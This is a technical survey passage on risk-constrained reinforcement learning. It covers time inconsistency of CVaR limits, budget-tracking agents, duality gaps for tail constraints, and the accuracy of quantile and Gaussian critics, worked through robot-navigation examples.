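An agent that reapplies a tail limit partway through an episode may have to abandon its original plan, even if nothing unexpected has happened. At the start of the trip, the robot's best plan is to go fast half the time after an expensive first stage. Suppose it completes that stage and applies the same limit again, looking only at trips that have already cost 20. If it still goes fast half the time, the worst half of these trips all cost 30, which is over the limit. To stay within the limit, it could go fast only a quarter of the time.

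This is called time inconsistency. It arises because the original limit took into account the trips with a zero-cost first stage, which the robot now ignores. An agent with $b$ in its state can carry out the original plan because it keeps the threshold chosen at the start.

The original limit applies to static risk, which is the risk of the total cost as judged at the start. Dynamic risk, also called nested risk, applies the risk measure afresh at each step:

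$$\rho_t(s)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c_t+\rho_{t+1}(s')\big).$$

This recursion needs no memory and never produces a change of plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that apply a static one repeatedly in this way.

The drawback is that the dynamic CVaR may be far from the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose each of 100 steps costs 0 or 1 with equal chance. The worst tenth of outcomes at any single step cost 1, so the dynamic CVaR at 10% is 100, while the worst tenth of whole episodes average only about 59. In the ledge example, the dynamic CVaR is too low instead. Within the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, the chance of a slip is 1%, so the dynamic CVaR is $100(1-0.99^{100})$, or about 63. The worst tenth of crossings actually average 95, so a designer who set a budget of 70 for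 the dynamic CVaR would approve a robot that should have failed the limit.

Many distributional agents take a third approach and choose each action by the CVaR of future cost alone. Moghimi and Ku cite Lim and Malik's 2022 finding that this optimises neither static nor dynamic risk. WCSAC's tail estimate raises a similar concern because it also leaves out the cost already accumulated.

### Carrying a risk level instead of a budget

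The remaining budget can take any value in a wide range, so a table of states that includes it is large. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making: a CVaR Optimization Approach* (2015), Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Their method was also meant to find the best policies for every $\alpha$ at once.

The method rests on a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

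$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\,\xi(s')}(C\mid s').$$

The number $\xi(s')$ is the share of the worst episodes that pass through $s'$, divided by the share of all episodes that do. It lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$, and its average is 1. The agent that tosses a coin to choose between the ledge and the detour takes the ledge in half of its episodes. The worst 5% of its episodes are all on the ledge, so $\xi=2$ there and 0 on the detour. The worst 5% of all episodes are therefore the worst 10% of ledge crossings, which average 95.2. Averaging the two CVaRs at 5% did not give this figure.

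The 2015 method searches for the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each risk level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this step can give the wrong policy, however fine the grid of risk levels is.

An example shows what goes wrong. On half its trips, a robot comes to a junction with three routes. On the other half, it has only one route, which costs 10. The aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst half of all trips.

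| Route at the junction | Cost | Worst half at the junction | All trips at the junction | Worst half of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gamble | 100 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Middle | 22 or 0 with equal chance | 22 | 11 | 16 |

The middle route is the best choice, as the last column shows, but the recursion never selects it. At the junction, the steady route has the lowest CVaR for risk levels below 50%, and the gamble has the lowest for levels above 50%. At exactly 50% they tie at 20. The recursion then divides the worst half of trips between the junction and the single route in the way that gives the highest cost. This is an equal division, so the recursion predicts a CVaR of $(20+10)/2=15$, which no policy can achieve. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of the steady route, its true CVaR is 20.

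The recursion assumes that the robot makes two incompatible choices. If the robot takes the steady route, trips through the junction cost more than all the others, so they make up the whole of the worst half and the risk level at the junction should be 100%. But at 100% the recursion uses the gamble's average cost of only 10, which a robot taking the steady route cannot achieve.

Hau and colleagues trace the error to swapping the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid only under a condition that earlier papers had assumed. Their result contradicts claims or conjectures in at least six papers. The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy that ignores the risk level, and a similar decomposition works for VaR. Bäuerle and Ott's method avoids this problem because both of its searches are minimisations, which can be done in either order.

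Godbout and Durand (2025) explain in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* when the recursion misjudges a policy. They check whether every point of every possible history can be given a risk level that agrees with both the true worst episodes and the policy's actions. The recursion gives the policy's true CVaR if such levels exist. Otherwise, it makes the tail look better than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety limit. In the junction example, the steady route requires a level of 50% or less, but the true worst trips require 100%.

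Godbout and Durand prove that a single policy can't always be optimal for every starting risk level, at least if it doesn't randomise. In an example from Hau and colleagues, agents that start with risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a level of 50%, yet each needs a different action there. A better algorithm can't resolve this conflict, because the current risk level doesn't contain enough information to determine which action each agent needs. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

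### Charging for overshoot as it happens

Bäuerle and Ott's method has its own difficulty, which is that the agent learns about its overshoot only at the end of the episode. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the charge over the steps. In terms of costs, the charge at each step is the amount by which that step increases the overshoot:

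$$(c_t-b_t)^+-(-b_t)^+ .$$

Suppose the threshold is 20 and three steps cost 8, 15 and 4. The first step leaves 12 of the budget and incurs no charge. The second takes the total 3 over the threshold, so it incurs a charge of 3, and the third incurs a charge of 4. The charges add up to 7, the total overshoot. The best policy is the same as before, but the agent now learns which steps caused the overshoot.

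The change also fixes a problem in the theory for tasks with no fixed end, where the old method has no final step at which to apply the penalty. Its Bellman update only multiplies the current estimate by $\gamma$ and shifts it, so any bounded estimate shrinks to zero and the critic learns nothing. Muni and colleagues prove that their update converges to the correct answer from any bounded starting estimate.

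The agent also learns more from each step, because an observed cost shows how the budget would have changed from any starting value. The algorithm can therefore update every budget level in its table at once. A single training run covers all starting thresholds, and a quick search then finds the right threshold for each $\alpha$. This recovers much of what the 2015 method was meant to provide, because the agent starts with a different $b$ for each threshold.

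Muni and colleagues tested the method only on a small grid with craters, where a table could hold 5,000 budget levels. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters. Their bound on the worst-case error from rounding the budget is large: with $\gamma=0.99$ and a limit on the worst tenth, it is 990 times the spacing between levels. They suggest that neural networks could avoid the rounding by taking the continuous budget as an input, but they have not tested this.

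### Reading the thresholds from a critic

A spectral risk measure can need many thresholds, and searching over all of them is slow. Moghimi and Ku avoid the search with a distributional critic. Their algorithm trains a policy with fixed thresholds, then computes new thresholds from the distribution the critic predicts at the start of the episode, and repeats both steps. This takes less computation than the search that Kim, Cho and colleagues use.

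Moghimi and Ku prove that if each round finds the best policy for its thresholds, the objective never gets worse from one round to the next. However, the algorithm may still not reach the best policy. In the junction example, suppose the robot always takes the steady route, where trips cost 10 or 20 equally often. Any threshold from 10 to 20 gives the correct CVaR of 20. If the algorithm picks 20, the steady route has no overshoot and the middle route has some, so the robot never switches to the middle route, even though it is better. A threshold of 10 would make the robot switch in the next round.

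Moghimi and Ku still use the 2015 decomposition, applying it to the trained policy to describe how the agent's attitude to risk changes during an episode. They don't use it to choose actions.

### Training on many budgets

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply budget tracking to larger tasks with neural networks. Their agent, UCP, limits the average excess over the budget:

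$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-d)^+\big]\le\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon=0$, this constraint requires every episode to stay within the limit. Because the excess is never negative, no policy could then have any slack, so the multiplier could rise but never fall. A small positive tolerance makes slack possible and allows for accidents that no policy can prevent. The constraint also limits the tail, since setting the threshold to $d$ in the CVaR formula gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d+\epsilon/\alpha$ for every $\alpha$.

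UCP adds a quantile critic to SAC, starts each training episode with a random budget between 0 and 30, and learns a separate multiplier for each budget. It tracks undiscounted cost, although its critic discounts future cost. Tracking discounted cost would mean dividing by $\gamma=0.99$ at each step, which over 1,000 steps would multiply an early cost by about 23,000. A version that tracked discounted cost performed much worse. No theorem covers UCP's mixture of discounted and undiscounted costs.

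The table compares versions of the agent on CarGoal1, a harder driving task than Car Goal, with a budget of 25.

| Limit on | Budget in the state | Starting budget | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | no | fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Mean cost | yes | fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Mean cost | yes | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
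| Average excess | yes | fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average excess | yes | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Adding the budget to the state did not reduce breaches under the mean limit, as expected, because that limit gives the agent no reason to track its cost so far. Breaches fell only when Moghimi and Ávila Pires also switched to the stricter excess limit. They didn't test the excess limit without the budget in the state, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from tracking the budget and how much came from changing the limit.

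Training with random starting budgets gave the agent more reward than training with a single budget of 25, but also led to far more breaches. The breaches were mild, though. UCP's average excess was about 0.6, so the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of at most 31. The version with a mean limit and no memory had an average cost of at least 48 in its worst tenth.

UCP earned more reward than every baseline on all 16 navigation tasks, but budget tracking doesn't explain that advantage. Among the methods that kept their mean cost within 25 on CarGoal1, the best earlier one earned a reward of 29.1, while the version of UCP with neither memory nor a tail limit earned 36.7. The distributional critic and other parts of the design probably matter more.

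The same approach can track several budgets at once, a case that Sootla and colleagues left open. In CarGoal2, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the agent separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With each budget at 15, the agent earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while the agent with a single budget earned a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. Each extra budget adds a number to the state, a cost critic and a multiplier.

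## Whether Lagrange multipliers still work when the limit is on the tail

WCSAC, QCPO, UCP and the algorithms of Chow and colleagues all use a Lagrange multiplier to limit something other than average cost. But the theorem that justifies multipliers, proved by Paternain and colleagues, establishes a zero duality gap only for problems where reward and cost are both expected sums. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) object that earlier work on tail limits, including that of Chow and colleagues, never showed a meaningful relation between the constrained problem and the Lagrangian that the algorithm optimises.

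### Two compliant policies that break the limit together

Suppose policy X costs 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, while policy Y costs 50 in every episode. At $\alpha=10\%$ both have a CVaR of 50, since the worst tenth of X's episodes is half disasters and half clean runs. Now let the robot toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between them. A cost of 100 occurs in 2.5% of episodes and a cost of 50 in half of them, so the worst tenth averages

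$$\frac{2.5\%\times100+7.5\%\times50}{10\%}=62.5 .$$

With a limit of 50, X and Y each comply, but a policy that picks between them by coin toss does not. X's worst tenth included clean runs that lowered its average cost, and in the worst tenth of the mixture, Y's episodes replace those runs.

The threshold formula explains why this happens in general. X's CVaR comes from a threshold of 0 and Y's from a threshold of 50, but the mixture's CVaR comes from a single threshold applied to both. The best threshold for the mixture is 50, where the formula gives 75 for X and 50 for Y, an average of 62.5. The CVaR of a random choice between policies can therefore be higher than the average of their CVaRs, but never lower. This doesn't contradict subadditivity, which is about adding two costs in the same episode.

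If a fair coin toss decides which of two policies to run, the mean cost is exactly halfway between the two policies' mean costs. Paternain and colleagues' proof relies on this when it averages the visits of two policies and concludes that the reward curve is concave. Some limits on the tail lack this property, but chance constraints have it, because the probability of exceeding a budget also averages exactly.

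### From a bad mixture to a duality gap

Suppose a robot can take a rough road, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50 in wheel wear, or a detour, with a reward of 6 and no cost. The average cost over the worst tenth of its trips may be at most 25. If the robot takes the rough road on 5% of trips, half the trips in that worst tenth have a cost of 50 and the other half have none, so their average cost is exactly 25. The robot's average reward is then 6.2, the highest that any mixture of the two routes can achieve within the limit.

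The multiplier bound is much higher. With a price of $\lambda$ per unit of CVaR, the best Lagrangian value is

$$D(\lambda)=\max\{\,10-25\lambda,\ \ 6+25\lambda\,\},$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=0.08$, where it equals 8. The duality gap is 1.8. Under a mean budget of 25 the bound would also be 8, but there a robot could reach it by tossing a fair coin. Under the CVaR limit, that coin toss has a CVaR of 50.

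With a multiplier of 0.08, always taking the rough road and never taking it both score 8, while the correct 5% mixture scores 6.2. An algorithm that finds the best policy for each multiplier would therefore alternate between the two extremes and never select the mixture. Averaging over the policies saved during training restores the guarantee for limits on the mean, but it doesn't help here because the average of the two extremes violates the limit.

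A multiplier algorithm can still work when there is a gap. As long as the robot takes the rough road on fewer than 10% of trips, each extra percentage point adds 0.04 to the reward and 5 to the CVaR, so the two effects cancel at a multiplier of 0.008. An algorithm that starts near the detour, changes the policy in small steps and damps its oscillations can settle at 5%. That policy is only a local optimum of the Lagrangian, because always taking the rough road would score higher, at 9.8, with the same multiplier. This is consistent with Chow and colleagues' proof, which guarantees a locally optimal policy but not the absence of a gap.

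### Freezing the threshold

The gap closes if the threshold $\nu$ is held fixed and the state includes the accumulated cost. As in CVaR-CPO, the limit is then an ordinary one on the average overshoot, which may be at most $\alpha(d-\nu)$. In the rough-road example with $\nu=0$, the frozen formula scores always taking the rough road as 500 instead of 50, because that policy can no longer choose the threshold that suits it. The bound becomes

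$$\max\{\,10-475\lambda,\ \ 6+25\lambda\,\},$$

with a minimum of 6.2 at $\lambda=0.008$. This is the reward that the robot can really earn.

A chance constraint needs no threshold, because the indicator cost turns it into a limit on an average. In the ledge example with $\varepsilon=5\%$, the best multiplier is 42 and the bound is 8.1. The robot reaches this bound by taking the ledge on 52.5% of trips.

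The conditions of the zero-gap theorem must still hold. The overshoot is bounded if each step's cost is bounded and episodes have a maximum length. As $\nu$ approaches $d$, a policy has less room to stay strictly within the CVaR limit, and at $\nu=d$ it has none. The theorem also assumes that every term is discounted, including a charge at the end of the episode. If the state includes the step number $t$, the designer can cancel the discount by dividing the charge by $\gamma^t$.

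Someone still has to find the right threshold, and this search can have several peaks. Add a third road to the example, with a cost of 20 on every trip and a reward of 7. The best reward for each threshold is then:

| Threshold $\nu$ | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward | 6.20 | 6.18 | 6.15 | 6.20 | 7.05 |

A search that starts at a threshold of 0 and accepts only improvements stays there. At a threshold of 20, the third road has no overshoot, so the robot can take it on 98% of trips and the rough road on the rest. In principle, the 2024 spectral-risk method avoids getting stuck at 0 because it uses an outer search over thresholds.

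### Policies that forget or cannot randomise

The zero-gap result for tail limits depends on the agent's memory. Suppose an episode has two steps. At each step the agent can take a shortcut, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or wait, with no reward and no cost. At most half of the episodes may have any cost.

A robot that remembers its first choice can take the first shortcut in half of its episodes and take the second in those same episodes. It then exceeds the budget in 50% of episodes and has an average reward of 1. This shows the usual flaw of the indicator cost, which is that a second violation in the same episode adds no cost. A robot without that memory does best by taking each shortcut 29% of the time, for an average reward of 0.59, even if it knows which step it is on. The multiplier bound is 1 for both robots, so the robot without memory has a gap of 0.41.

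The proof for averages fails for the tail because, when states leave out the accumulated cost, how often a policy visits them determines the mean cost but not the tail. For example, an agent could toss one coin to decide whether to take both shortcuts or neither, or it could toss a new coin at each step. The two policies produce the same visits and the same mean cost of 1, but the first incurs some cost in 50% of episodes and the second in 75%.

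If policies must be deterministic, a gap between the best achievable reward and the multiplier bound can return even with full memory, as it can under a mean limit. In the two-stage trip of the previous section, the best plan under the CVaR limit went fast after half of the expensive first stages, for an average reward of 9. A robot that must always do the same thing in the same situation has to go slow after every expensive first stage. Its average reward falls to 8, while the multiplier bound for a threshold of 20 remains 9.

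### Optimized certainty equivalents

Lee and colleagues extend the fixed-threshold argument to a whole family of risk measures. For a random cost $C$, an optimized certainty equivalent has the form

$$\rho(C)=\min_{\nu}\big\{\nu+\mathbb{E}[g(C-\nu)]\big\},$$

where $g$ sets how heavily to count costs above and below $\nu$. One can read $\nu$ as a fixed amount set aside in advance and $g$ as the price of whatever differs from it. Choosing $g(x)=(x)^+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $g(x)=x$ gives the mean. With $g(x)=(e^{\kappa x}-1)/\kappa$ the minimum is $\frac1\kappa\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa C}]$, the entropic risk, which penalises large costs exponentially. Every member of the family becomes an ordinary average once $\nu$ is fixed.

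Their partial duality theorem applies Paternain and colleagues' result at each threshold separately. If $L$ is the Lagrangian, then

$$\max_{\nu\in I}\,\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\nu,\lambda)=\max_{\nu\in I}\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,\max_\pi L(\pi,\nu,\lambda).$$

We can swap the order of optimization over the policy and the multiplier, but optimization over the threshold stays outside both. The swap is valid when $I$ is an interval containing the best threshold and, for every threshold in $I$, some policy is strictly within the limit. Representing the policy with a neural network can reintroduce a duality gap, as it can for a limit on the mean, and the bound on the gap has the same form. Because $I$ is not known in advance, Lee and colleagues recommend searching over all thresholds from a sensible starting point. If the condition fails, they claim only an approximate solution.

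The theorem concerns single steps rather than whole episodes, because Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the cost of a step drawn at random from the agent's discounted visits. Suppose two robots have episodes of 100 steps, and each step on which a robot touches something has a cost of 1. One robot touches something on ten steps of every episode, and the other on every step of one episode in ten. Leaving discounting aside, both touch something on a tenth of their steps, so the CVaR over the worst tenth of steps is 1 for both. But the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 10 for the first robot and 100 for the second. A per-step limit doesn't require the agent to track its past cost, but it doesn't limit the tail of the episode cost.

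Lee and colleagues leave open whether full duality, in which the choice of threshold also moves inside the search over multipliers, holds without conditions. The rough road example suggests that it doesn't. If the robot chooses at every step between a cost of 50 with a reward of 10 and no cost with a reward of 6, and the worst tenth of steps may average a cost of at most 25, the arithmetic is the same as for trips. The best average reward per step is 6.2. Partial duality gives a bound of 6.2, at a threshold of 0, while full duality gives a bound of 8.

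### Training with a moving threshold

The algorithm treats the policy search as a black box. In each round it:

1. trains a policy, for example with PPO, on a reward adjusted for the current threshold and multiplier;
2. runs that policy to collect at least one trajectory;
3. takes a small step on the threshold to raise the Lagrangian and a small step on the multiplier to lower it.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. Lee and colleagues prove that the thresholds approach a point where small changes no longer help, if training always comes close enough to the best policy. As the three-road example shows, such a point may be far from the best one. With noisy estimates, the bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, so halving the error $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. Every round includes a full policy search.

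Lee and colleagues tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, adding random noise to every action. The table shows average results for the last ten episodes with the simplest robot, with unconstrained PPO for comparison.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
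| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The costs are very low, but ten episodes without any cost are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a cost in up to 26% of episodes. The table also gives little evidence about duality, because a multiplier on the mean might have done as well, and Lee and colleagues didn't run one under the same conditions.

Tests with walking robots under a speed limit are more informative. In 100 episodes after training, the learned threshold matched the quantile of the speed distribution where the worst fraction begins, as the theory predicts. The multiplier hovered around a steady value, but only after Lee and colleagues tuned the step sizes and trained for 5 to 18 million steps.

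### A correct price that doesn't identify the policy

Multipliers can be insufficient even when the duality gap is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with limits on long-run averages. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in a base, $R_0$. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task and puts the agent in each place a third of the time.

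A step in the base earns 1, and a step in $R_1$ or $R_2$ earns $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the best policy ties with every bad one. Therefore, no fixed pair of multipliers singles out a policy that spends enough time in both regions.

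Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. At the correct multiplier both kinds must therefore be optimal, which is why the ledge and the detour tie at 0.42.

Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state and to keep updating it after training. During training, the agent sees random multiplier values and learns the best behaviour for each. In use, the program updates the multipliers after every few steps:

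$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\big[\lambda_i+\eta\,(\text{required share}-\text{recent share of time in }R_i)\big]_+ .$$

The multiplier now records how far the agent has fallen behind. When the shortfall in $R_1$ has pushed $\lambda_1$ high enough, the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays until $\lambda_1$ drops again. The sequence of policies is feasible as a whole, even though no single policy in it is. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and that the average reward is within a multiple of $\eta$ of the best possible. In a test with four regions and requirements from 5% to 20%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

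A standard algorithm that keeps training while in use also switches back and forth, but far more slowly, because it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In the three-place example, $\lambda_1$ passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't change until about 390,000, and the shortfall kept growing in between.

The remedy would fix the fleet in which half the robots had a mean cost of 9.5 because each robot was permanently assigned one saved policy. If each robot carried its own multiplier from trip to trip, it would alternate between the ledge and the detour, and its average cost would approach the budget. The guarantee covers averages over an unlimited run, so it doesn't limit the cost of any particular episode.

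The same scheme should also work for a CVaR limit with a fixed threshold, although Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did not consider one. In the rough-road example with $\nu=0$, the average overshoot may be at most 2.5. One trip with an overshoot of 50 is 47.5 over this limit, and 19 trips on the detour, each 2.5 under it, offset the excess. The robot would therefore take the rough road once in 20 trips, which is the 5% mixture that the CVaR multiplier could not produce.

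### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a duality gap can also arise when the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range. In a robust constrained problem, the reward and each constraint are evaluated separately, each under its own worst model in that range.

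In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step in its home state. It can also try to visit a second state, where it earns 1 unit of a separate score that must reach a set level, and then returns home. An attempt fails with a probability between 25% and 75%. The lowest failure rate is the worst case for the reward, because the agent is away from home more often, while the highest is the worst case for the score.

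The gap of 21/22 that Ma and colleagues report is not valid, because it assumes a required score of 1 when no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. At an achievable required score of 0.1, their formulas give a best reward of 1.727 and a multiplier bound of 1.755, so there is still a small gap of 0.027.

Whether Lagrange multipliers work also depends on what the agent can remember. An agent could choose at random at the start of each run, and remember its choice, so that it attempts the visit at every opportunity in 45% of runs and never in the rest. It would then earn the full 1.755 and meet the requirement. An agent that sees only its current state would have to attempt the visit 42% of the time to match this score under the high failure rate and 37% of the time to match this reward under the low one, so no single probability does both. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof of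 a zero gap for a different class of policies.

CVaR is a worst case as well. It can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi C],\qquad 0\le\xi\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1,$$

where $\xi$ changes how much each episode counts. At $\alpha=10\%$ an episode can count for up to ten times its normal share, and the highest average comes from giving the worst tenth all the weight. A CVaR limit is therefore a limit on mean cost under the least favourable reweighting, and that reweighting changes with the policy, just as the worst model may in a robust problem.

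The counterexample doesn't carry over directly to CVaR, though, because Ma and colleagues' models vary separately for each state and action, while CVaR caps the total reweighting of a whole episode. Choosing a policy by coin toss at the start closes their duality gap, but this kind of randomization causes the difficulty with CVaR. Fixing one number also turns CVaR's worst case back into an average, a remedy that a general set of models may lack.

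Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm, rectified robust policy optimization (RRPO), that uses no multipliers. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance, the next update reduces only that violation. Otherwise, the update improves the reward. The algorithm also records the best policy that has met the constraints. After $T$ rounds, the reward falls short of the best by at most about $1/\sqrt T$ plus an error proportional to the width of the range of models. More training cannot remove this second error, which was missing from an earlier version of the proof.

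On a small grid where the robot might slip, RRPO took a long safe route, while the non-robust method it builds on took a short risky one. This shows the value of planning for slips, but it doesn't test whether multipliers hurt performance. A comparison on a simulated running robot with an energy limit does test this. RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust method with multipliers, though on only one task.

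Dropping the multiplier would not by itself solve the rough-road problem. An RRPO-style algorithm that started with the detour would increase its use of the rough road to 5% of trips and stop there. If it started with the rough road on half of its trips, the CVaR would be 50, the same as at 40% or 60%, so small changes to the policy would not show how to reduce it. With the threshold frozen at 0, however, the measured violation falls with every trip the robot moves to the detour.

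## How accurately learned critics estimate rare high costs

Holding the threshold fixed turns a CVaR limit into a limit on average overshoot, but the agent still has to estimate that overshoot, often with a critic. If the critic estimates the average cost of the worst tenth of ledge crossings at 61 when it is actually 95, a policy that appears to meet a limit of 61 exceeds it by more than half.

### A bell curve on the ledge

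A Gaussian critic makes this error even when its mean and variance are exactly right. On the ledge, the direction of the error depends on the worst fraction $\alpha$:

| Worst fraction $\alpha$ | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.9 | 19.0 |
| 10% | 61.0 | 95.2 |
| 1% | 87.7 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 108.3 | 100 |

The critic's estimate for the worst thousandth of crossings is higher than the cost of any possible crossing. Adding a fixed safety margin would not correct the error, because the estimates are too high in some cases and too low in others.

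Tangri and Calliess cite results that give the opposite extreme. Among all distributions with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest possible CVaR is

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} .$$

For the worst tenth, this multiplies $\sigma$ by 3, while the Gaussian formula multiplies it by 1.75. The result on the ledge is 97.6, only slightly above the true 95.2, so at this level hardly any cost distribution would cause a larger error in a Gaussian critic than the ledge does.

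Learning more of the cost distribution doesn't help if the algorithm ignores the extra detail. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) train a quantile critic in their safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), but put only its mean and standard deviation into the Gaussian formula. With 32 quantiles trained on complete ledge crossings, this gives a CVaR of 60.5, while averaging the critic's highest values directly would give 93.8. They acknowledge that their measure isn't coherent, but chose it because the usual CVaR formula needs an extra threshold variable, which had destabilised training in earlier experiments.

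### Slips that round to zero

A quantile critic can also fail to capture rare high costs because of how it is trained. When trained one step at a time, a critic with 32 quantiles rounds the 0.1% chance of a slip to zero at every step of the ledge. A critic that learns the probabilities of two fixed costs, 0 and 100, keeps that chance.

More experience doesn't solve the problem. Mark Rowland and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for a fixed policy and a table of values, quantile temporal-difference learning (the sampled version of these updates) converges with probability 1 to the same answers as exact updates followed by rounding to the available quantiles. On the ledge, the only such answer is zero. At the last step, a slip raises the highest value 63 times as much as a clean step lowers it, but there are 999 clean steps for every slip, so the value soon falls back.

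Adding quantiles helps eventually, but not smoothly. The table shows what exact one-step training gives at the start of the ledge.

| Number of quantiles | Predicted chance of a slip | Predicted CVaR, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0% | 0 |
| 500 | 0% | 0 |
| 600 | 16.7% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 95.0 |
| True distribution | 9.5% | 95.2 |

With 600 quantiles, each value represents a probability of 0.17%. At every step, the critic rounds the 0.1% chance of a slip up to 0.17%, which adds up to 16.7% over 100 steps. The critic previously missed this risk and now overstates it by three quarters.

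Most implementations use a smoothed loss, which changes the result slightly. The size of the change depends on $\kappa$, the error size at which the loss turns from quadratic to linear. Ovinnikov and colleagues use $\kappa=1$ with their 32 quantiles. With these settings, the highest value on the ledge with one step left is 0.063. Each earlier step can add at most another 0.063, so neither the values at the start nor the estimated CVaR can exceed 6.3. Dividing all costs by 100 while keeping $\kappa=1$ would let the full cost of a slip affect the estimate, but the loss would then be quadratic over the whole range, and minimizing it would no longer give a quantile.

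An implicit quantile network draws its levels at random, so it can in principle represent any probability, but small ones are hard to learn. Suppose the last remaining step has a 0.1% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The true quantile curve is then 0 up to a level of 0.999, where it jumps to 100. An update that draws 32 levels has only a 3% chance of drawing any above 0.999. A smooth network may therefore predict 0 there too, and training would then pass the error back to earlier steps.

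### How many episodes inform the estimate

Measuring the costs of complete episodes avoids these rounding errors but requires enough costly episodes. Tangri and Calliess analyse how precise such measurements are. They use the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the quantity it estimates. For a batch of $N$ episodes, it grows in proportion to:

- $1/(pN)$ for the indicator cost, where $p$ is the probability of exceeding the budget;
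- $1/(\alpha N)$ for CVaR;
- $1/(fN)$ for the mean and second moment in Cantelli's condition, where $f$ is the share of episodes with any cost at all.

The same rates hold for the policy gradients. If a policy exceeds its budget in 2% of episodes, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 breaches, and the measured breach rate is typically off by 22%. At 0.1%, the batch contains about one breach and the typical error is 100%. A walking robot uses some battery in every episode, so $f=1$ and all 1,000 episodes help estimate the moments, however small the permitted breach probability.

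This advantage depends on costs being common. On the ledge with a budget of 25, every episode that incurs any cost also breaches the budget, so $p=f$ and the moments depend on the same few slips. The ledge also does not meet the theorem's conditions, which require a positive VaR and zero probability that the cost exactly equals the VaR.

Another assumption, which matters more for rare disasters, is that among the episodes that contribute to an estimate, the average square of the sampled quantity is at most a fixed multiple of its squared average. Suppose every trip on the gravel path costs 10, except that one in a thousand ends in a crash costing 10,000. Every trip has some cost, so $f=1$, but the crashes account for 99.9% of the second moment. A batch of 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimated variance is zero. As crashes become rarer, the assumption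 excludes such cases, including the harms for which a designer most needs a tail limit.

The analysis also assumes that the mean and second-moment terms in Cantelli's condition don't nearly cancel, and that the constraint's value isn't close to zero compared with the part estimated from samples. A policy exactly at its limit breaks the second assumption.

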